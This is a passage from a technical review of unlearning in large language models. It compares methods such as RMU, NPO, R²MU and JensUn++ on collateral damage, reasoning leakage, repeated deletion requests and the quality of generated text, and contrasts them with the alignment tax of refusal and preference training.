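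Multiple-choice tests can also be insensitive to damage that perplexity detects. On distant topics, perplexity more than doubled while accuracy fell from 59.0% to 56.2%.

Su and colleagues predict a ratio that measures how much of the forgetting spills over:

$$\rho=\frac{\log(\text{perplexity after}/\text{before on the test passages})}{\log(\text{perplexity after}/\text{before on the forget set})}$$

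A ratio of 0 means no spillover, and a ratio of 1 means that unlearning affected the test passages as much as the forget set. The average figures for ascent on Llama give a ratio of about 0.81 for passages on the same topic and 0.54 for passages on other topics.

The predictor uses 80 features, such as the length and variety of the passages and the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and texts on similar subjects have nearby embeddings. The predictor does not use gradients or any unlearned model. On a topic not in its training data, the best of three types of predictor explained 87% to 89% of the variation in the ratio for UNDIAL, 71% to 75% for gradient ascent and 58% to 69% for NPO. Choosing the best type after seeing the results slightly inflates these figures. The distance between the two sets was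 the most informative feature, and the harm was smaller when the sets were further apart.

It is less clear how well the predictor ranks risky cases, which Su and colleagues see as its main use. They report a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.90 between predicted and actual damage for UNDIAL, but elsewhere give 0.59 for UNDIAL on Llama under what seems to be the same test, without explaining the difference. The predictor must also be trained on completed unlearning runs that use the same model and method, 90 of them in these experiments, so it would be worthwhile only for a developer who expects many more requests. Su and colleagues did not test RMU, whose damage seems to depend more on trigger words than on distance.

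### Models that reason step by step

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and this chain can leak forgotten knowledge, a problem that ordinary chat models mostly don't have. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Model Unlearning* that the chain can contain the knowledge even when the final answer is wrong. They applied RMU to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 61.8% to 30.7%, but a judge model found relevant knowledge in 19.7% of the chains of thought.

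Small errors also add up over a long solution. If a model gets each of 50 steps right 99.5% of the time, it completes the whole solution without error about 78% of the time. If unlearning lowers the success rate of each step to 98%, that figure drops to about 36%. The same change would hardly affect an MMLU score, because the model only has to choose a letter. The usual retain set of encyclopaedia text contains no chains of thought, so nothing in the objective directly protects them.

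Wang and colleagues' method, R²MU, adds two losses to RMU. They split the forget text into segments, prompt the model to reason about each one, and push its activations on that reasoning towards RMU's random vector, so that the model forgets in its reasoning too. They also hold the activations close to the original model's on worked solutions from LIMO, a set of mathematics problems, to protect other reasoning. They tested the models on AIME 2024 (a mathematics contest for school students), MATH-500 (competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The scores are in percent.

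| Model and method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Reasoning average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before unlearning | 33.3 | 86.0 | 38.9 | 52.7 | 53.0 |
| 8B, RMU | 26.0 | 86.4 | 36.0 | 49.5 | 46.0 |
| 8B, R²MU without the LIMO loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| 8B, R²MU | 33.3 | 84.2 | 40.4 | 52.6 | 46.4 |
| 14B, before unlearning | 53.3 | 93.8 | 50.0 | 65.7 | 73.4 |
| 14B, RMU | 33.3 | 72.9 | 40.5 | 48.9 | 68.2 |
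| 14B, R²MU without the LIMO loss | 6.7 | 26.2 | 17.7 | 16.9 | 68.2 |
| 14B, R²MU | 50.0 | 91.0 | 48.0 | 63.0 | 68.4 |

The 8B model without the LIMO loss solved none of the reasoning problems, yet its MMLU score was within half a point of RMU's. GPQA has four options per question, so a score of zero means the model was not even guessing. The three unlearned 14B models also have similar MMLU scores, but their reasoning averages range from 16.9 to 63.0. NPO, which Wang and colleagues tried on the 14B model, scored zero on all three reasoning tests.

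RMU lowered the 8B model's reasoning scores by about 3 points on average. Most of that drop was on AIME, which has only 30 problems, so it could be noise. The 14B model's average fell by 17 points, with a large drop on every test. When the forget set was a collection of safety examples instead of WMDP, RMU again left the 14B model with a reasoning average of 47.0, compared with 64.8 for R²MU.

The LIMO loss restored reasoning but did not improve MMLU scores, which stayed 5 to 7 points below the original with every method. This matches the retain-set experiments, in which the model kept the kinds of abilities it continued to train on. LIMO's mathematics problems also closely resemble two of the three reasoning tests, although the recovery on GPQA's science questions suggests that the protection extends somewhat further. Raising the weight of the loss from 0.25 to 1 lifted the 8B model's MATH-500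 score from 40.0% to 84.2%.

Wang and colleagues also tried simpler ways to stop leaks. They forced the model to begin with an empty chain of thought, or penalised words such as "wait" that signal second thoughts. Neither reduced leakage by much, and both left reasoning slightly worse than plain RMU did.

### Losses under repeated requests

Deletion requests arrive over time, so a company may have to unlearn repeatedly, each time starting from a model that earlier requests have already damaged. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, distinguish two ways the harm builds up. *Accumulative decline* is the sum of the damage from each request. *Cascading degradation* comes from overlap between requests. Unlearning one person's data also weakens the model's memory of similar data that someone else later asks to delete,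 so the same amount of training is excessive when that later request arrives.

They showed this on TOFU by using NPO with a retain loss to unlearn five groups of authors in turn. Before they unlearned each new group, the probability of its answers had already fallen well below the starting value. For comparison, they also unlearned each group separately from the original model, to about the same degree of forgetting. Unlearning the groups in turn reduced utility more per request than unlearning them separately, and the gap widened as the requests continued.

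Wuerkaixi and colleagues also prove a version of this for gradient ascent on a logistic model with two correlated data sets. Unlearning the second set moves the weights further if the model has already unlearned the first, because of the factor $1-p$ from the theory section. If earlier requests have lowered an answer's probability from 90% to 50%, the first step of ascent on that answer is five times as large. NPO's push fades as the model forgets, but this does not always prevent the problem, because NPO measures forgetting against a reference model. If a developer resets that reference at every request, the push returns to full strength.

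The proposed remedy, ALKN, fine-tunes a copy of the model on the data to be forgotten and then subtracts the resulting change from the weights. It sets weaker training targets for material that the model has partly forgotten, steers different requests towards different weights, and lowers the learning rate for weights that earlier requests changed. The model reportedly kept over 95% of its utility after the full sequence of requests, while some other methods left the model with none.

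Even a small loss per request matters when there are many requests. When Peleg and colleagues unlearned four topics in succession, the best method lost about 0.4 points of retain accuracy per topic. If losses continued at that rate, a hundred such requests would lower retain accuracy by about 40 points. Losses may not accumulate at a constant rate, and few experiments run long enough to show whether they do.

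### Collapses that reverse and collapses that do not

One study does run to a hundred requests. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, had Yi-6B, an open model, unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code in up to 100 successive steps. They then fine-tuned it briefly to see whether its abilities came back, drawing on the forgotten data, similar retained data or unrelated text. Write $E$ for the model's score on a task, $\theta_0$ for the original weights, $\theta_u$ for the weights after unlearning and $\theta_r$ for the weights after the brief retraining. They define the two kinds of collapse as

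$$\text{reversible: } E(\theta_u)\ll E(\theta_r)\approx E(\theta_0),\qquad \text{irreversible: } E(\theta_u)\approx E(\theta_r)\ll E(\theta_0)$$

The next table shows accuracy on the retain set, in percent, after 100 requests at three learning rates. The original model scored 65.5. Each cell gives the score after unlearning, then the score after retraining.

| Method | Rate 0.000003 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00003 |
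|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 14.4 → 65.2 | 6.2 → 65.0 | 0.0 → 1.8 |
| Gradient ascent with cross-entropy | 65.5 → 65.5 | 3.1 → 65.1 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 3.2 → 63.2 | 6.2 → 64.8 | 6.2 → 1.6 |
| NPO | 64.1 → 65.4 | 52.3 → 65.5 | 37.9 → 45.6 |
| NPO with KL | 65.5 → 65.4 | 64.3 → 65.6 | 55.9 → 54.2 |

Gradient ascent with cross-entropy scored about 3% at the two higher learning rates. A short retraining restored all of the lost performance at one of these rates and none at the other. The method did no damage at the lowest rate, so less than doubling the learning rate can make a harmless run severely damaging. After retraining, adding KL to gradient ascent did not help at any of the three rates, while NPO with KL preserved performance best.

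Xu and colleagues found the same split in mathematics. They had Qwen-2.5-7B unlearn problems from a mathematics data set and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, where it had scored 80.1% before unlearning. After six unlearning requests with gradient ascent, it scored zero at both the lowest and the highest learning rate. Retraining raised its score to 83.2% after the lowest rate but only to 1.1% after the highest. With NPO, the model still scored 74.1% at the lowest rate before retraining, but at the highest rate its score fell to almost zero and retraining did not restore it.

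To explain the difference, they compared the models' internal activations before and after unlearning. They argue that in the reversible cases, where the activations kept much the same structure, small changes to the weights near the output were enough to spoil the answers. In the irreversible cases the damage ran through many layers, but a benchmark that checks only answers gives both cases the same score.

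A collapse that reverses easily is a mixed result for safety, because the unwanted knowledge can return along with everything else. At the middle learning rate in the table, accuracy on the forgotten data after retraining was 80% to 84%, above the original 78.9%. Retraining on harmless material carries a similar risk. Ko and colleagues repaired their LLMU model by fine-tuning it on the questions it had failed. With a cross-entropy loss, no adjacent question still had the lowest score, but the model gave harmful replies to 10% of the harmful prompts, up from none. A new search still found questions on which it scored 1 about 65% of the time. A KL loss, which pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, cut that figure to 15%, but the model then gave harmful replies to 90% of the harmful prompts.

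## Generated text: whether better scores mean better answers

Most scores for general ability in these experiments come from multiple-choice exams, but people mostly use language models to write. Both abilities fail when unlearning goes badly wrong. In the sweeps that Peleg and colleagues ran on the Challenger topic, every model whose MMLU score fell near the level of guessing also wrote replies that a judge model almost always rated worse than the original model's. A steady MMLU score is a much less reliable sign of how well a model writes. Some models with steady scores write nearly as well as before, while others produce repetitive text that the judge almost never prefers to the original's.

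### Supplied tokens and written tokens

The likelihood score for an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is a sum over positions:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

At every position, the software gives the model the correct earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. If the model assigns the second token a low probability, the score drops once, and the model still predicts the third token from correct text. In free generation, the model's own tokens replace $y_{<t}$, so one bad token becomes part of the input for everything after it. Peleg and colleagues point out that a model that starts an answer wrongly never reaches the later positions where training taught it to behave correctly. Their method JensUn++ therefore gives the first token half of each answer's weight in the loss.

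The gap between scores and generated answers is widest in multiple-choice tests. Suppose the original model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 5%. After unlearning, it gives them 0.06%, 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.005%, and puts nearly all the rest on a stray symbol. The letters are still ranked in the same order, so the test score doesn't change. But when the model writes its answer, it produces the stray symbol more than 99% of the time.

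Cross-entropy and KL retain losses have the same limitation because they also use supplied tokens. They train the model to continue good text, but they don't directly train it to continue text that contains its own mistakes. If the model writes the same word three times in a row, it then has to continue from a context that ordinary retain text rarely contains.

Loss computed on supplied tokens can also make forgetting look better than it is. After training with the older JensUn, the model often writes "No" repeatedly instead of the intended "No idea". When Peleg and colleagues trained JensUn++ to refuse immediately after each forget question, the training loss fell below $10^{-6}$, but the model revealed 48% of the facts under at least one wording of the question.

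They fixed this by training on answers that start badly. Half the time, the training text is the refusal alone. Otherwise, it begins with the first $i$ tokens of the original answer and then switches to the refusal, with the probability of each $i$ proportional to $1/i$. For a three-token answer, prefixes of one, two and three tokens occur about 27%, 14% and 9% of the time. With this change, the model revealed none of the facts. JensUn++ has no matching step for retain questions, so the model isn't trained to recover from a bad start on ordinary topics.

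### Measures of text quality

TOFU scores written answers with ROUGE-L recall, the share of the right answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's output. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that this misses several kinds of damage. They used gradient ascent and a cross-entropy retain loss to make a model unlearn some TOFU authors, then asked it where to find the Eiffel Tower. The model named Paris, then kept writing "work work work". Its ROUGE-L recall was still a perfect 1, because recall ignores anything after the match.

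ROUGE-L also gives a lot of credit for matching wording. One retain question asks how many novels a fictitious author has published, and the right answer is an eight-word sentence containing "nine". A model unlearned with NPO and a retain loss wrote the same sentence with "five", then added a list of invented titles, two of them repeated. Seven of the eight words match, so the wrong answer scores 0.875. Even a reference model that had never seen the forgotten authors scored 0.41 on questions about them. GPT-4o classed 74% of that model's answers as hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

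Yuan and colleagues add three measures to cover these cases:

- **Token entropy** detects repetition. It equals $-\sum_i f_i\log_2 f_i$ divided by $\log_2 n$, where $f_i$ is the share of the output taken up by the $i$-th distinct token and $n$ is the number of tokens. An output in which every token is different scores 1. If a 16-token output has eight different tokens followed by "work" eight times, it scores 0.625.
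- **Cosine similarity** compares meaning. A separate model turns the answers from before and after unlearning into embeddings, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, with negative values set to zero.
- **The entailment score** checks facts. A classifier decides whether a reader of the model's answer would infer that the right answer is true, and the score is the share of answers that pass.

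They then take the harmonic mean of these three scores, ROUGE-L, and the two probability measures from TOFU. If five of the six scores are 0.9 and the sixth is 0.1, the result is 0.39, so one bad failure lowers the result sharply even when the other scores are high.

Cosine similarity treats the original model's answers as correct, including its mistakes. Varied nonsense gets the top score for token entropy. Token entropy also counts single tokens, so it can miss a repeated phrase whose words all differ. Other researchers therefore measure the entropy of *n-grams*, runs of $n$ consecutive tokens, where a lower value means more repetition. Peleg and colleagues use runs of two and three tokens, measured on replies of up to 1,000 tokens to 500 requests from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions for chat models.

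None of these measures asks whether a reply is helpful. For that, Peleg and colleagues use another language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as a judge. It sees the replies of the original model and the unlearned model to 100 AlpacaEval requests and picks the better one or declares a tie. The score, which they call relative generation quality, is

$$\text{RGQ}=\frac{\text{wins}+0.5\times\text{ties}}{\text{wins}+\text{losses}+\text{ties}}$$

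where a win means that the judge preferred the unlearned model. A value of 50% means the two models are equally good, so it is a mistake to read 47.5 as less than half marks. Over 100 comparisons, the distance from 50 is half the difference between wins and losses. A score of 47.5 means five more losses than wins, and 37.5 means 25 more.

### Judged quality after four topics

The next table shows MMLU accuracy and judged quality after three models had each unlearned Peleg and colleagues' four topics in turn. All figures are in percent, and every method includes some kind of retain loss.

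| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | Llama, judged quality | Ministral-3-3B, MMLU | Ministral, judged quality | Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU | Qwen, judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.0 | – | 65.3 | – | 79.8 | – |
| GradDiff | 57.2 | 47.4 | 65.6 | 44.9 | 79.8 | 41.4 |
| NPO | 58.2 | 37.5 | 66.0 | 46.4 | 78.6 | 12.5 |
| PDU | 58.5 | 47.5 | 67.0 | 41.3 | 78.5 | 8.1 |
| JensUn | 58.9 | 38.1 | 64.1 | 40.3 | 79.7 | 27.3 |
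| JensUn++ | 57.8 | 48.5 | 64.5 | 45.9 | 79.7 | 36.2 |

On Llama, NPO and PDU both scored slightly higher on MMLU than the original model. When a judge compared their replies with the original model's, PDU's won about as often as they lost, while NPO's lost far more often. JensUn had the highest MMLU score but almost the lowest judged quality. On Ministral, PDU raised MMLU by 1.7 points, but the judge rated its replies clearly worse than the original model's. With 2,000 MMLU questions, the sampling error is about one point, so small gains like these are probably noise.

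The mismatch between MMLU and answer quality is clearest for Qwen, where MMLU varied by only 1.3 points between methods but judged quality ranged from 41.4 down to 8.1. The lowest score was PDU's, and it means PDU lost about 84 more comparisons than it won in every 100. PDU's replies were also far more repetitive than the original model's, with an n-gram entropy of 400 compared with 808. NPO's entropy was lower still, at 382. These values seem to be in hundredths of a bit. If so, the original model's text was about as varied as a random mix of 270 equally common word sequences, and NPO's about as varied as a mix of 14.

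Repeated unlearning seems to have caused much of this damage. When Qwen unlearned all four topics at once, judged quality was 39.5 with PDU and 39.9 with NPO. The smaller models did not show this pattern. With PDU, Llama scored much lower when it unlearned the topics together (32.0) than one after another (47.5).

Accuracy on short retain questions, which the models answered in their own words, reflected some of the damage that MMLU scores did not. On Qwen, it fell from 52.0% to about 30% with NPO and PDU. It did not fall with JensUn, even though JensUn's judged quality was only 27.3. Most correct answers are one to four words long, so there is little text in which a reply could go wrong.

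A model can lose facts close to the forgotten topic and still write helpful replies to general requests, so judged quality also misses some of the damage. GradDiff, for example, had the best judged quality on Qwen, but its retain accuracy fell by more than 11 points. When Peleg and colleagues tuned the methods on a single topic, they looked for settings with a judged quality of at least 40, so the low scores for Qwen came from methods they had already screened for good writing.

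### The retain weight and the learning rate

The best evidence that retain losses help both kinds of score comes from NPO on the Challenger topic. As the weight of the retain loss rose from 0.5 to 5, MMLU recovered to its original level, and the writing improved too. These are the judged-quality scores, in percent, for all the methods in the weight sweep that use a fixed forget loss and a varying retain loss:

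| Method | Retain weights | Judged quality at each weight |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.5, 1, 2, 5 | 49.0, 48.4, 45.9, 46.5 |
| NPO | 0.5, 1, 3, 5 | 23.7, 37.4, 41.5, 46.0 |
| JensUn | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 | 45.5, 44.5, 45.4, 46.5 |
| PDU | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 36.2, 42.8, 39.9 |
| RMU | 0.25, 1, 3 | 46.5, 47.0, 44.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.5, 1, 2 | 34.2, 33.2, 30.3 |
| WGA | 0.5, 1, 2, 5 | 34.7, 38.8, 34.7, 35.5 |
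| SatImp | 0.5, 1, 2 | 33.2, 33.8, 30.1 |
| UNDIAL | 0, 0.25, 1 | 9.6, 3.0, 2.6 |

NPO's n-gram entropy also rose with the retain-loss weight, from 516 to 678, compared with 752 for the original Llama model. Both the judge's results and this measure of repetition kept improving between weights of 3 and 5, after MMLU had stopped rising. GradDiff, JensUn and RMU were already near parity at the lowest weight, so a heavier retain loss could improve them only slightly.

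A heavier retain loss did not improve SimNPO, WGA or SatImp. At every weight, their MMLU scores matched or slightly exceeded the original model's, but the judge preferred the original's replies by a wide margin. A developer who tuned the retain weight by MMLU would have stopped at the first value and shipped a model that writes noticeably worse. With Ministral, raising NPO's retain weight from 0.5 to 2 raised MMLU from 60.2% to 65.8% but judged quality only from 49.0 to 52.6, so MMLU revealed damage that the judge's scores did not.

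The learning rate affected the generated text much more than MMLU scores. The next table uses the same topic and Llama model, with each method's loss weights held fixed.

| Method | Learning rate | MMLU (%) | Judged quality (%) | N-gram entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.000005 | 56.2 | 44.9 | 725 |
| NPO | 0.000008 | 56.0 | 37.4 | 624 |
| NPO | 0.00001 | 55.0 | 31.5 | 551 |
| NPO | 0.00002 | 54.0 | 9.4 | 209 |
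| PDU | 0.000001 | 58.3 | 49.0 | 734 |
| PDU | 0.000003 | 58.7 | 39.9 | 648 |
| PDU | 0.000005 | 57.9 | 21.5 | 362 |
| PDU | 0.000008 | 56.1 | 17.7 | 292 |
| RMU | 0.00003 | 57.7 | 47.0 | 739 |
| RMU | 0.00007 | 55.6 | 41.5 | 735 |
| RMU | 0.0001 | 50.5 | 37.4 | 732 |
| RMU | 0.0003 | 23.5 | 3.6 | 566 |

Quadrupling NPO's learning rate lowered MMLU by only 2.2 points, but judged quality fell from 44.9 to 9.4 and the text became extremely repetitive. The same happened with PDU. On Qwen, its highest learning rate left MMLU at 78.8%, one point below the original model's, but judged quality was 4.0.

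With RMU, by contrast, MMLU had already fallen by 7.5 points at a learning rate of 0.0001, while the text was almost as varied as before. RMU changes a few middle layers and leaves the later ones unchanged, which may be why it preserves fluent writing better than knowledge. The methods fail in different ways, so the same drop in MMLU can come with different losses in text quality.

### Gibberish on forget questions

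Peleg and colleagues separately measured how often the models wrote gibberish in reply to questions about the forgotten topics. This is a different matter from general quality, since some developers would accept nonsense on forbidden subjects, as Yao and colleagues did. Before unlearning, all three models wrote gibberish in reply to fewer than 1% of the questions. These are the percentages after unlearning the four topics in turn:

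| Method | Llama | Ministral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 84.1 | 94.1 | 30.2 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 12.8 | 30.2 |
| PDU | 79.6 | 58.0 | 91.8 |
| JensUn | 77.2 | 73.2 | 91.9 |
| JensUn++ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GradDiff on Llama shows why the two measures need separate columns. The model wrote gibberish in reply to most forget questions, but its replies to general requests were nearly as good as the original model's. The retain loss had confined most of the visible damage to the topics the developer wanted removed. But when asked which college friend went to India with Steve Jobs, a harmless question close to one of the forgotten topics, the same model repeated the word "space".

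A low rate of gibberish is not necessarily good either. NPO's replies were more often readable, but some were false and damaging. When asked about Britney Spears's mental-health crisis, the NPO model invented a sexual scandal. Peleg and colleagues consider both gibberish and harmful inventions unacceptable on ethical and legal grounds. JensUn++ avoids both by training the model to give a complete refusal.

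### Answers after hazardous questions

The experiments in *RA²* on unlearning hazardous knowledge measure both likelihood scores and written answers, so the two can be compared directly. Ling and colleagues put a WMDP question before each of 500 MMLU questions. They measured the log-probability that Zephyr-7B gave to the full right answer, then had the model write an answer of up to 32 tokens. They used ROUGE-L, in percent, to measure how much that text overlapped with the right answer and with the original model's text. They also counted *degenerate* outputs, meaning empty, extremely short or highly repetitive ones.

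| Method | Log-probability of right answer | Overlap with right answer | Overlap with original model's answer | Degenerate outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −10.99 | 27.91 | 100 | 0 |
| GradDiff | −757.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100 |
| RMU | −14.72 | 18.13 | 27.96 | 0 |
| RMU-LAT | −95.42 | 5.48 | 13.74 | 1.8 |
| RA² | −11.00 | 20.99 | 43.73 | 0 |

Log-probability and generated text rank the methods in the same order, but the RA² model looks fully repaired when judged by log-probability and only partly repaired when judged by the text it writes. It assigns the right answers almost the same log-probability as the original model does, but its written answers overlap less with the right answers, and more than half of the original wording has changed.

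GradDiff is the extreme case. On MMLU questions with a hazardous term among the options, it picked the right letter 47.3% of the time, well above chance. When Ling and colleagues asked it to write the answers to 500 such questions, every output was degenerate. Its perplexity per word on the right answers was about $8\times10^{37}$, versus 1.58 for the original model. Much as in the example with the stray symbol, the model could still rank the four letters but could no longer write a sentence.

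RA²'s advantage over RMU depended on the test. On the questions with a hazardous term among the options, the two methods' answers overlapped about equally with the original model's (49.00 for RA² and 49.16 for RMU). Both methods also matched the right answers slightly better than the original model did, although they had lower multiple-choice scores on these questions. ROUGE-L against the right answers was low for every model here, including the original at 15.00, so it leaves little room to detect harm. It is also hard to say how bad an overlap of 49 is, because there is no control for how much harmless retraining would change an answer's wording.

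Individual replies show problems that the scores don't measure. Ling and colleagues asked models which blood cells carry oxygen, in a prompt that began with a note saying the question came from a biosecurity review. The RMU model wrote an unrelated passage about people involved in accidents in 2019. That reply is neither empty nor repetitive, so it would probably not count as degenerate. The RA² model correctly named red blood cells but wrote "containtain" and "proteintein" in the next sentence. Its answer would count as correct on an exam, but a reader would notice that something was wrong with the model.

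They also tested written answers on BLUR, where the score is the share of the original model's answer that reappears in the unlearned model's. On retain questions alone, adding a KL retain loss raised the score from 0.23 to 0.29 for gradient ascent and from 0.19 to 0.20 for NPO, while RMU scored 0.56 and RA² 0.57. On prompts that combined a forget question with a retain question, the KL loss lowered NPO's score from 0.06 to 0.03. Even the original model scored only 0.24 on these prompts, because it words an answer differently when it also answers another question. The KL loss did little to preserve the model's writing in this test, unlike in the Challenger sweep.

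### The direction in which a model forgets

RMU pushes activations on forget text towards a point in a random direction, and the choice of direction can change how the model writes about everything else. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replace the random direction with one that represents a concept such as truthfulness. They train a simple classifier to tell the activations of true answers from those of false ones, and use its weights as the direction. They push activations on forget text in this direction and keep RMU's retain loss.

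With Mistral-7B, both versions forgot the WMDP material about equally well, scoring 25.5% with a random direction and 25.0% with the truth direction. Their MMLU accuracy was also similar, falling from 59.6% to 53.6% and 53.0% respectively. But on open questions from TruthfulQA, the ROUGE-L score, which measures how closely written answers match the reference answers, was 40.4 with the random direction and 54.6 with the truth direction, compared with 40.6 before unlearning. The truth-direction model's written answers thus improved by this measure even though its MMLU accuracy fell.

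This improvement does not mean that the model had recovered, because the test suited the method and word overlap with truthful answers does not measure fluency. Dang and colleagues built the truth direction from half of TruthfulQA's questions and tested on the other half. More generally, unlearning can alter behaviour that MMLU does not measure, in useful or harmful ways. When they steered Zephyr-7B towards positive sentiment in the same way, the share of negative film reviews that it classified correctly dropped from 82.5% to 43.9%. With a random direction, it dropped only to 77.1%. The two versions had similar MMLU scores, 54.8% and 55.8%.

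### Rankings and whole distributions

Other kinds of training can also damage a model's writing without lowering its ranking scores. ECHO, from October 2026, reports a case of preference training in which the model's generated text collapsed but its ranking accuracy did not fall. Ranking accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. Suppose the preferred answer's probability falls from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-30}$ and the rejected answer's from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-40}$. The model still ranks the pair correctly, but it has moved nearly all the probability it gave these two answers to other texts, which ranking accuracy doesn't measure.

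FADE, a metric from 2025, scores a model's whole output distribution instead of relying on a few chosen answers. In principle, a researcher can do this by sampling texts from the unlearned model and a reference model, then computing the probability each model assigns to the other's texts. If the unlearned model produced gibberish, the reference model would assign that text an extremely low probability, so the unlearned model would score much worse even if it still gave the right answers reasonable probabilities. The comparison needs a good reference model, which TOFU provides but WMDP does not.

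### Limits of judges and short outputs

Judge models are reliable for only some tasks. Peleg and colleagues had 14 people repeat a sample of their judge's work. The people and the judge disagreed about gibberish in only 4 of 278 cases, but people often disagreed with each other about the quality of replies. Three people judged each ordinary comparison, and all three agreed in only 54.1% of cases. The 14 people were not unanimous on any of the three comparisons they all judged.

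The judge gave the unlearned models an average quality score of 47.3, and the people gave them 44.1. The judge scored PDU higher than the people did, and JensUn++ lower. PDU's score of 47.5 on Llama, which looks like near-parity, is therefore probably a little too high.

The judge's verdicts also depended on the order of the replies. It chose the second reply in 21.5% of comparisons and the first in 16.5%. When Peleg and colleagues swapped the order, the verdict changed in 55.3% of the cases that were not ties in both orders. They therefore counted a win only when the judge chose the same reply both times. The remaining cases presumably count as ties, which pull the score towards 50 and make damaged models look closer to the original than they are.

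Small differences in judged quality mean little. If a quarter of 100 comparisons produce a winner, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so GradDiff's changes across the retain weights, from 49.0 to 45.9, could easily be noise. NPO's drop to 9.4 is too large to be noise.

Two of the other tests cover only short outputs. Ling and colleagues stopped the written answers at 32 tokens, and Peleg and colleagues stopped the answers to forget and retain questions at 50, so neither test would detect a model that answers correctly and starts repeating itself a hundred tokens later. The n-gram entropy test allows 1,000 tokens, but it measures only repetition and uses general requests. The experiments on retain data suggest that most of the harm is close to the forgotten topic, but nobody in these experiments judged long replies there. The closest evidence comes from Ko and colleagues, who found a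 high share of useless replies to harmless questions built from words in the forget set.

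## Comparison with refusal and preference training

Most safety training aims to change how a model responds without changing what it knows. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and preference training teaches it to write answers that people rate highly. Both can lower the model's scores on ordinary tasks, which researchers call the *alignment tax*. If they harm general abilities as much as unlearning does, much of the damage described so far comes from fine-tuning on narrow data, and a better forget loss alone would not remove it.

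### Losses with a floor

In refusal training, a developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and trains the model with cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the refusal. This loss cannot fall below zero. It is 0.69 when $p$ is 50% and 0.01 when $p$ is 99%, where the gradient is almost zero. The loss used in gradient ascent has no lower bound, so training keeps changing the model's weights after it has forgotten the answer.

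Preference training is less tidy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, with the loss

$$-\log\sigma(\beta m),\qquad m=\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the margin $m$ measures how far the model has shifted towards the preferred answer since training began. The gradient on each pair is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$. With $\beta=0.1$, this factor is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 when the margin reaches 10 and below 0.01 when it reaches 50. The updates therefore weaken, as they do in NPO. The DPO loss is also bounded below by zero, but it never reaches zero, and the model can keep raising the margin by making the rejected answer less likely.

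A floor limits how long the training pushes, but the model can still lose a good deal before the loss gets there.

### The size of the tax

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is an early systematic study of how preference training harms a model's other abilities. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to write answers that score well with a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between answers. Lin, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on chat conversations and then trained it to be helpful and harmless. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, the reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the model trained on those. As the reward rose, scores for reading comprehension and for translation from French kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions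 rose at first and then fell.

The drop can be much larger in reasoning models. Huang, Hu and colleagues (*Safety Tax*, 2025) started from s1.1-32B, a version of Qwen's 32B chat model trained to reason at length. That training had raised its reasoning scores but also made it far more likely to answer harmful questions. They then trained it for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe replies, taken from one of two data sets. DirectRefusal gives every question the same short chain of thought followed by a refusal, while SafeChain contains long chains of thought. The table shows accuracy on the three reasoning tests and the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer, all in percent.

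| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 65.2 | 40.4 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 91.6 | 58.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 48.8 | 35.4 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 87.4 | 51.5 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but lowered its reasoning score by about 31 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. RMU caused a smaller loss of 17 points when it was used to unlearn WMDP's hazardous topics from a 14B reasoning model. SafeChain lowered the score by 7 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful prompts.

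Neither data set included harmless questions, so the model had no examples of when to reason at length. A model could fit DirectRefusal perfectly by thinking briefly about everything, much as models trained on narrow forget sets learned to fail on any mention of "Challenger". This explanation of the harm is only a guess. A short chain of thought is probably not harmful in itself, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a finding that safety data with shorter reasoning gives a better balance of safety and reasoning ability.

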